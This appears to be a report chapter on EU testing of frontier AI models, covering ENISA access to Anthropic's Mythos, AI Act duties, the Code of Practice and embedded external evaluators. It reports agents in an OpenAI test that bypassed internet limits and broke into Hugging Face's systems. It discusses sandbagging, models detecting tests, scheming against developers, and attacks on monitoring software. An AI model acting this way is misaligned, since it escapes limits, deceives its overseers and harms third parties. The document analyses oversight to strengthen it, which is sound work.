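A sealed environment is of limited use without the models that most need testing. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic limited access to vetted organisations, and ENISA did not get access until September, five months later.

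The delay looks shorter when counted from the release of the version that ENISA received. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts it at three months, because selected partners got Mythos 5 in June. Access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came about a week after its launch on 3 September, according to the French technology site Clubic.

Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes what delayed the EU's access to Mythos. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and the two sides then negotiated its type and scope for months. Meanwhile, the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, then later eased the restrictions. The EU also had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could start, according to Digital Watch's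 *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A public body with such safeguards already in place would have had one less thing to negotiate.

ENISA does not have access to Mythos 5.1, the newer version. Bloomberg's source said that the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get the new version either. An evaluator that tests Mythos 5 carefully may still know little about the version that Anthropic's customers use next.

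Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties of providers of models with systemic risk, such as evaluating those models. The Commission cites it in that sense in a note in the Action Plan on how providers manage risk. Article 92 gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access. Clubic and TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* both present the tests as one of the first uses of Article 55 and say it lets regulators examine dangerous models directly, which the Act does not support.

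The timing also suggests an agreement, since Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission's spokesperson credited "constructive engagement", and access to one version but not the next looks more like a negotiated deal than a regulator's order. The new powers may have strengthened the Commission's position in August, but Clubic itself reports that the Commission did not say whether political pressure had played a part.

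### Testing open models from China

ENISA and the JRC can test *open-weight* models without anyone's agreement, because anyone can download the models' parameters. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 EU officials confirmed to Politico that both bodies were testing some of these models.

The JRC's tests are part of a wider study that compares Chinese models with leading American and European ones. The study covers the models' capabilities, performance, limitations, risks and possible uses in science, according to the Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki, quoted in LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and did not ask the Chinese developers for special access or licences. The Commission has no plans to use the models for its own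 work. A second official said that safety and security were not the main focus, so the study should not be read as a security check of Chinese AI. ENISA is separately testing a couple of Chinese models, its executive director Juhan Lepassaar said.

An evaluator that holds a model's parameters can test it with no outside connection, so the developer sees neither the questions nor the results, and no company or government can withdraw the model during testing. But the evaluator needs its own machines, and a model with a trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 25 chips.

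A dangerous test result is harder to act on when the model is open. If ENISA found that a closed model could attack power stations, the maker could restrict it the same day. Copies of an open model would stay on thousands of computers, so the useful response would be to warn the power stations' owners and help them fix the flaws.

### The planned blueprint for access

The Commission and ENISA also planned to write a European blueprint for structured access to models with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026. *Structured access* means that a developer releases a model in stages or only to approved users. The Commission accepts that safety can justify this but objects that companies often don't disclose how they choose these users. The blueprint does not appear to have been published as of December.

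The blueprint is meant to set criteria for different kinds of organisation, including EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. It should also set security conditions for those who get access, create a simpler route for eligible organisations, and encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes. It should set out how the EU will respond if a company or a foreign government cuts off a model. The Commission will separately explore buying access jointly with Member States.

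The blueprint will be guidance and create no new duties for developers. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the Action Plan itself has no legal force. Developers have some reason to follow the blueprint, because the Code of Practice gives staged access as an example of a way to reduce risk, and a company could cite the blueprint when explaining how it chose its users.

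Agreed criteria and security conditions could have shortened the months of negotiation between Anthropic and the EU over Mythos, but they would not have lifted the American restrictions. During their first weeks, those restrictions shut out EU customers regardless of the customers' safeguards. The contingency measures are therefore the first part to check when the text is published. Open models that ENISA has already tested are the obvious fallback, if they perform the task well enough.

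The Commission lists researchers among the organisations the blueprint should cover. But a university group would need a sealed environment to meet the security conditions, and the Commission describes its new platform mainly as a service for infrastructure operators and public authorities. Unless ENISA also admits researchers to the platform, a group could qualify for access to a model and have nowhere suitable to test it.

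## What the AI Act asks of those who make the largest models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The amount of computation used in training largely determines whether a provider has only the basic documentation duties or also the heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of its abilities. Whether a given model qualifies is open to dispute, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a simpler test. Under this test, a model counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

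Training the Riga model took about $4.2\times10^{22}$ operations, less than half that figure. By the Commission's test it is not a general-purpose model, so the start-up would have none of the duties in this section. Training the same model on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of one trillion would put it above the threshold.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens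 of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that its model will pass it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Providers have to budget for a training run of this size, so they usually know well in advance. A provider can include arguments against the classification in its notification. For example, a model trained with slightly more than $10^{25}$ operations may by now be far behind the leading models, and low scores on hard tests would be the obvious evidence. The Commission decides whether to accept the arguments.

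### What every provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four documentation duties, two of which do not apply to most open models.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Open model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | Exempt |
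| Policy for respecting copyright | No publication required | Applies |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Applies |

Evaluation results go in the file for the authorities. Companies that build on the model are entitled only to enough information for a "good understanding" of what it can and cannot do, along with the details in Annex XII, such as the number of parameters, the licence and the type and origin of the training data. A few pages might be enough to satisfy this. A company that needs the error rate on Estonian letters should therefore ask for it in the contract or measure it itself.

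The Code of Practice has a standard form for this documentation, and AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the form as user-friendly. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, as the table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows.

### Research models and open releases

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption for models still in development ends when they are released. Public funding does not extend it. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes public authorities and other bodies, even when they give their models away for free. A university consortium that releases a general-purpose model will therefore normally be a provider, just as a company would.

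An open model qualifies for the exemptions in the table only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider publishes the parameters and architecture. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider loses the exemptions if it charges for commercial use under a second licence or collects personal data from users for anything beyond security. Models with systemic risk cannot qualify.

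Someone who adapts another provider's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts the limit for models with systemic risk at a third of $10^{25}$ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is about 2.3 million GPU hours, more than 40 times the Fast Lane ceiling, so almost nobody with an ordinary EuroHPC grant will reach it by accident. Anyone who exceeds this limit takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models.

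An evaluator who trains an open model further to bring out its dangerous abilities doesn't become the provider of the modified model if they keep it in the laboratory, because they haven't placed it on the market.

### The duty to evaluate, and the status of the Code

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

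The Act does not list the evaluation protocols. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills much of this gap. A group of outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on the chapter. Providers can follow the Code until a harmonised standard appears. Those that follow neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

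Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still reject that argument. The Code's opening page states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 53 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it writes that following it brings this presumption.

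### From a risk to a Model Report

A provider that follows the Code first writes a *Framework*, a standing document on how it assesses risks and when it will hold a model back. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that newcomers can copy freely. Before releasing a model, the provider takes it through the whole process.

The provider starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a criminal gang with modest skills might use the model to lock a regional hospital's computers.

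Next, the provider models the risk by tracing the steps from the model to the harm. The gang must find a flaw, get in, spread through the network and encrypt the patient files. If gangs can already buy encryption software, testing whether the model can write it is of little use, so the provider should concentrate on the earlier steps. The provider then evaluates the model on those steps and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows the estimate to be a word such as "moderate" or a number, which makes estimates from different providers hard to compare.

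The provider compares the result with acceptance criteria that it set out in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks these are tiers, mostly levels of capability that a test can measure, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Suppose that the critical tier is breaking into 30 of 100 test networks, and the model breaks into 22. The margin of error is about eight points. If the provider also knows from experience that outsiders usually find prompts that add five more, the cautious figure is

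$$22 + 8 + 5 = 35,$$

and the provider should treat the tier as reached. The Code requires a safety margin of this kind but leaves its size to the provider.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not release the model as it stands. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or at first give access only to vetted users. Then it must repeat the assessment.

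The Model Report records all this for the AI Office. It explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. It also covers how the provider ran, elicited and scored each evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is few. If the model cheated in one run out of ten, five random samples would miss it with a probability of

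$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The AI Office can request more samples, and for agent tests it should.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about the threshold | 2 weeks after passing it or learning that the model will |
| Finish the Framework | 4 weeks after notifying, and at least 2 weeks before release |
| Send the Framework to the AI Office | 5 business days after finishing it |
| Send the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report and the AI Office's acceptance of the provider's good faith |
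| Update the Model Report | At least every 6 months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

The Code has no approval step, so a provider can release a model the same day it sends the report, and the AI Office may find a weak evaluation only when the public is already using the model. The Office can still request information later, as it first did in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

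### What the Code demands of an evaluation

The Code requires a test result to be accurate for the test itself (*internal validity*), to hold outside the test (*external validity*), and to be reproducible by other people. In the hospital scenario, a practice network without human defenders could overstate the danger, so the provider should record how it differs from a real hospital's network. To make the result reproducible, the provider may have to give the AI Office its test data and code through a secure channel.

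Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers must match the skills of the people in the scenario and give the model the tools it's likely to have in use. They must also guard against *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. However, the Code doesn't specify how skilled the hospital's attackers are. For a separate purpose, protecting models against theft, it defines an attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Providers could use the same definition here. Otherwise, one provider could test against two amateurs and another against ten professionals, and both could claim to have matched the scenario.

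The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight developers reported about elicitation with this part of the Code. The practices it recorded included flexible limits on how much text a model could use in cyber tests, and scores based on five attempts in tests of weapons-related knowledge. The comparison covers only what companies publish, so a developer could do more than it reports.

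The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests that members have a doctorate, have designed a widely used evaluation, or have three years of relevant work experience. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Providers must also supply enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, the team gets the version with the fewest safeguards and access to the model's internal workings. The team must also attack the safeguards, for example by retraining the model to ignore them.

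The provider must use qualified independent external evaluators as well as its own team, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office is developing criteria for these evaluators. If the provider searches early and finds none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, it may go ahead without them. It must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

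After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must not train on their tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Free access could help university groups more than any computing grant, since EuroHPC doesn't pay the fees for closed models. However, the provider chooses the evaluators, using criteria it writes.

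### Relief for small firms and for similar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger *small mid-caps*, can shorten the Model Report to suit their size. They may put one director in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee. They may also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but they must still carry it out. The European Parliament and Council added definitions of both groups to the Act in the Omnibus.

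The provider of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model needs no external evaluators, before or after release, and doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full process and been found to pose acceptable risks. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must not differ from it in ways that raise the risk.

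That margin is essential. If two models are equally capable and their scores vary by chance, the newer one will come out ahead on about half the benchmarks. The probability that it scores no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks is about

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

An established company can often use its own earlier model as the reference. A newcomer has none, and the Code allows it to use another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment. Downloading an open model's parameters probably isn't enough, since the developer may not have disclosed the training data. The relief therefore favours companies already in the market.

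Newcomers can benefit from a different exemption. A provider does not have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable model.

### A public consortium on an AI Factory

Suppose that universities and companies from several Member States train an open model on a EuroHPC machine. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second.
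- The training program uses 35 per cent of that capacity.
- The consortium gets either 25,000 chips, the whole of the largest AI Factory, or 2,000.

The time needed to reach $10^{25}$ operations with 25,000 chips is

$$\frac{10^{25}}{25{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35} \approx 1.14\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 13 days. With 2,000 chips it is about 165 days. Both runs use about 7.9 million GPU hours. The award in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, if it came from the largest AI Factory alone, would be about 5.5 million GPU hours, or 70 per cent of the threshold. EUROPA's actual award covers all of EuroHPC's machines, so its model could well pass. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches $10^{25}$ operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or later if its modular design uses only some of the parameters for each token.

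The consortium should decide in writing which member will place the model on the market, because that member becomes the provider. The provider must notify the Commission once it knows that the training run will pass the threshold. On 2,000 chips, that could be months before the run passes it. On the whole machine, the 20 business days for an evaluation would be about twice as long as the training, so the evaluators have to prepare their tests before the model exists.

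| What the consortium must evaluate | What public facilities could do |
|---|---|
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | An AI Factory can run the model. The practice targets need a sealed environment, and the ENISA and JRC platform isn't meant for compliance work |
| Help with biological and other weapons | Little at an AI Factory, since vetted specialists have to write the questions and judge the answers |
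| Signs that people could lose control of the model | Supply computing power, and separate computers that the evaluators can wipe |
| Ability to manipulate people | University researchers can run studies with volunteers, in several languages |
| Strength of the safeguards | An AI Factory suits this well, because retraining a model to remove its safeguards resembles ordinary training |
| Lighter tests while training continues | Support staff can run a harness on each saved version |

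The consortium must also evaluate the model for any further systemic risks that it identifies. These evaluations need relatively little computing. In the earlier example, running 200 agent tasks, fifty at a time, took 80 GPU hours. Ten runs of each task on three versions of the model would take 2,400 GPU hours, and doing this for all four compulsory risks would take 9,600, about 0.1 per cent of the training budget. People and secure environments are scarcer than computing. The evaluation capacity that the European Commission plans from 2027 must cover cybersecurity and could act as the external evaluator. It would not certify the model, and the consortium would still have to set its own tiers, decide whether to release the model and sign off the report.

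An AI Factory's staff could in principle be external evaluators even if the provider uses the Factory's machines, because the Code's test is whether the evaluator depends on the provider. But if the computing centre belongs to the consortium, its staff are part of the provider and don't qualify.

The hardest problem is the plan to publish the parameters, because the consortium could not recall the copies. If the tests showed that the model could substantially help attackers, the Code would require the consortium to hold it back or reduce the risk before release. But the funding contract might require publication, as the terms of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge do. Public funders should write an exception for this case into the contract before training starts.

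### Too heavy or too vague

Industry critics of an earlier draft of the Code argued that its duties for the largest models were too prescriptive and repetitive, and would lock in practices that change quickly. Meta refused to sign the final version. CSET replies that signatories face less paperwork and uncertainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. This is plausible even without the legal presumption of compliance that CSET claims signatories receive.

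Testing looks inexpensive beside training. One internal and one external evaluation for each compulsory risk would cost about $1.2 million, based on the earlier estimate of $155,000 for a first agent evaluation with human baselines. That is a few per cent of a training budget in the tens of millions. It excludes biology specialists, protection against theft and the cost of a later launch, each of which could cost more. The burden is heaviest for a consortium whose fixed grant did not include any of these costs.

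The complaint that the Code is vague is stronger. It often requires "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" methods without giving figures, and providers choose their own tiers and safety margins. A lenient provider could set its critical tier at 60 networks out of 100 where a strict one chose 30. However, fixed numbers would soon be out of date, as benchmarks show, and the Code requires providers to justify their choices to the AI Office. Publishing examples of tiers that the AI Office had accepted or rejected would reduce the uncertainty without putting numbers in the Code.

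The compute thresholds have the opposite fault, since they are precise but measure only the computation used in training. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said the criterion for general-purpose models was fairly straightforward and easy for companies to check. The $10^{25}$ threshold is also easy to check, and a developer can apply it before the model exists, when its abilities cannot be tested. But better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, and faster chips let more organisations reach the threshold. With chips four times as fast, the consortium's 2,000-chip run would pass it in about 41 days.

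Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. The Omnibus of July 2026 left $10^{25}$ in place. One option is to raise it to $10^{26}$, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The consortium would then need 132 days on the largest AI Factory to reach it, or about four and a half years on 2,000 chips, and few publicly trained models would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission would have to find dangerous smaller models itself and designate them one by one, so its ability to test models would become more important.

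## Independent evaluators and how they qualify

Under the Code of Practice, most providers of models with systemic risk must bring in external evaluators. The provider finds and hires them and negotiates the terms, which largely determine whether anyone else can rely on the results.

### What an outsider adds

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says external assessors bring independent methods and specialised expertise. It considers them a complement to a company's own safety work, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems better. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outsiders can also think of new ways to probe a model.

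Two teams working separately can also estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose that a provider's staff find 20 ways past a model's safeguards, and an external team finds 10, of which 5 are on the provider's list. Half of what the outsiders found was already known, which suggests that the provider's 20 are about half of the total:

$$\frac{20 \times 10}{5} = 40.$$

The teams found 25 different ways between them out of an estimated 40, so about 15 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. The true total is probably higher than 40, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap between their findings too large. The method also fails if the provider gives the teams its list at the start.

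In an early pilot in March 2026, one outside evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the exercise.

Independent evaluation addresses the developer's conflict of interest but not the limits of the tests. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, an external evaluator will report the same inflated score as the provider. Both AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation can't yet ensure that AI systems behave as people intend.

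### How the arrangement can fail

An evaluator who depends on one customer has a reason to please it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under EU audit law, an audit firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed company for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. If we use 15 per cent as a rough yardstick, an evaluator whose customers all pay the same amount would need at least seven of them to stay below it. Only a handful of companies train models above the systemic-risk threshold, so an evaluator that specialises in such models can hardly meet that standard without grants or other work.

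Some evaluators set their own rules to protect their independence. Apollo Research, an organisation founded in London that tests whether models deceive their developers, takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned. It also refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These rules address individual conflicts of interest but don't change who funds the organisation.

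The choice of evaluator can bias a result even when nobody is under pressure. Suppose a model can break into 22 per cent of practice networks, and five careful evaluators each test it on 100 networks. Each result will have a standard error of about four percentage points, and the lowest of the five will average about 17 per cent. If a provider ran these tests as pilots and hired the evaluator with the lowest figure, that evaluator could report its result honestly and still understate the danger. The Code offers some protection by requiring the provider to send the AI Office any external reports it has along with its Model Report. This rule would not cover a pilot that ended before anyone wrote it up.

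Short contracts make reassuring results almost worthless. Say that a model's safeguards have one serious hole, and that an evaluation team would need 20 working days on average to find it. If the team is equally likely to find it on any day, its chance of success within $t$ days is

$$1 - e^{-t/20}.$$

The last column below assumes that a buyer initially thought such a hole was as likely as not.

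| Working days | Chance of finding a hole that exists | Chance that a hole exists despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 63% | 27% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

A clean report after a week of testing barely changes the odds. Even after the 20 business days the Code suggests, the buyer in this example would still face a risk of more than one in four. Reports should therefore state how long the evaluators had to test the model.

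Restricted access has a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues point out that most external evaluators have used the same kind of internet connection as customers. That connection does not show how the company controls the model internally. Finally, the contract may let the provider withhold the findings. The Code's limit on delaying publication covers only outsiders who receive free access after release, so an evaluator hired before release has to negotiate the right to publish.

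### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The AI Office has been building a group of experts since 2024. The European Commission describes its Network of Evaluators as a mix of research institutions, companies and public bodies. Members joined by consenting at one of two workshops, in December 2024 and April 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that participants at the second workshop peer-reviewed external evaluations to help the Commission write secondary legislation on how evaluators must work. The Commission told EU lawmakers at the time that it planned no more workshops.

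Another workshop followed a year later, on the evaluators themselves. The European Commission published its *Call for participants* (2026) on 12 June and gave applicants nine days to apply. It sought people with experience of evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, or with a record of influential work on the subject. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended the online meeting on 15 July 2026.

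There the AI Office proposed a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. According to the European Commission, a qualified evaluator brings knowledge of the risk in question as well as skill in evaluation. An independent one is free from three kinds of influence by the provider:

- *Managerial* influence would exist if, for example, one of the provider's directors sat on the evaluator's board.
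- *Financial* influence covers cases such as an evaluator that owns shares in the provider or lives off its contracts.
- *Operational* influence could arise if the provider's engineers ran the tests and passed on only selected outputs.

The participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked the AI Office to clarify the scoring and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office replied at the meeting and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. The report doesn't bind providers, and the AI Office may revise the views in it as evaluation methods develop. Providers still have good reason to follow it, since the AI Office also judges whether they have complied with the Act.

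A system that scores evaluators on qualification and independence has to settle whether a high score for qualification can make up for a low one for independence. Suppose a biology consultancy scores 9 out of 10 for qualification but 3 for independence, because most of its income comes from the model's provider, and a university group scores 6 for both. Both average 6, but if the rule is a minimum of 5 on each scale, only the university group passes.

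A minimum is better for anyone who relies on the report, because an expert evaluator may still want to please the customer. But it could backfire in fields such as biological weapons, where few people have the knowledge. The Code excuses providers that find no qualified evaluator, so strict criteria could lead to fewer external evaluations. One solution is to let two organisations qualify together. The consultancy could write the questions while the university group ran the test and controlled the report.

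The AI Office looked for experienced evaluators to comment on the criteria, so many of those who did probably work for organisations that it will later score. They know best which criteria are workable, but established evaluators also benefit from rules that reward a long track record. The criteria apply to evaluators whom providers hire. Separate rules cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to examine a model.

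### Employee-like access

Since the July workshop, attention has moved to *embedded evaluation*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for its next workshop, published on 27 November 2026, defines this as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They usually work in the company's offices, as inspectors already do at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

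Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for embedding external evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, external evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months, and some of the most serious risks arise during that internal use. Many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

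An incident in July 2026 strengthened the argument. During an internal test, AI agents at OpenAI bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Testing a finished product could not have prevented this. METR and Redwood Research, another American non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

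In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access, and three proposals on how to provide it followed within weeks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an industry group of evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. GovAI's paper gives the most detail on practical arrangements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is narrower, focusing on *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

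| | Charnock and colleagues (GovAI) | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to employees who assess similar risks, or to senior safety researchers. The company must explain any refusal | Equal to highly privileged employees, including private talks with staff. Customers' data excepted | Equal to employees |
| Duration | Continuous, with repeated reviews as an interim step | Not specified | Long-term |
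| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter. The company may remove only sensitive information | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited check for sensitive information | Public reports on whether the company's safety claims hold |

The signatories of the open letter say the most about independence. They want no developer to own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment to depend on the findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Charnock and colleagues say more about how companies should respond to bad findings. They want a named senior employee to respond to each one, serious cases to go to the board, and the company to publish which recommendations it accepts. Neither group would give evaluators the power to stop a release.

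Apollo's proposal has the advantage that a reader can tell what the evaluators were trying to disprove. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the developer has to be able to make four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
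4. If the model reasoned about doing so, somebody would notice.

The third claim shows why access to the company's systems matters. Suppose that evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and find no attempt. Attempts could still occur in one session out of a thousand, because the chance of missing them all would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

In a million sessions, that would mean about 1,000 attempts. Reading more records helps only slowly. Testing the company's monitoring software is more efficient. For example, an evaluator could add staged attempts to the records and count how many the software flags. An outsider can't do this without access to the monitoring system.

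Evaluators who spend a year alongside a company's team may come to share its assumptions or hope to be hired by it. Rotating staff regularly reduces this risk, but each new arrival needs weeks to learn how the company works.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for a first round of pilots with four organisations. Each has a separate task.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
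|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published on internal-only models |
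| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements at length. He welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall far short of employee-like access, since they are brief and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

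Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell its readers so.

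The agreement comes closer to what the open letter asked for on publication than on access. The signatories wanted candid private talks with relevant staff, and employees selected by the company may be less candid. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment early in 2027. Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from the promise made in September. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, so they have reason to be critical, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

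Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The signatories of the open letter would rule out an evaluator with that kind of commercial tie. Faculty's staff may do the job expertly and honestly, but Accenture would probably score poorly on financial independence if the AI Office applied its criteria to the arrangement. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

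### The questions for January 2027

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluation at an online workshop in January 2027. It chooses participants on the basis of written proposals and will send them a summary of these beforehand. The questions in the call, which the European Commission presents as examples, fall under three headings:

- **Qualifications.** What should embedded evaluators have to show beyond the criteria discussed in July? How can confidential work count towards their record? Should there be public grades for them, and who would award the grades?
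- **Access.** Which internal models, training data, usage logs, monitoring systems and incident records should evaluators see? Should they stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals? Who settles a dispute when they want to widen the scope?
- **Transparency.** What may evaluators publish about their methods, their findings, and the access they received or were refused? On what grounds, and for how long, may a provider delay or redact a report? How should the report indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions?

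The workshop may also cover which risks suit this kind of evaluation, and whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait before taking a job with the provider.

Much of an experienced evaluator's best work is under non-disclosure agreements, so a system that scores publications would underrate that evaluator. If the AI Office accepted a provider's private reference, the provider would be helping to assess its own evaluator. The AI Office could read the confidential reports itself, since providers already have to send it any external reports they have on models with systemic risk. That would favour organisations that have already worked for large providers, and few such organisations are in the EU.

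### Who can do this work in Europe

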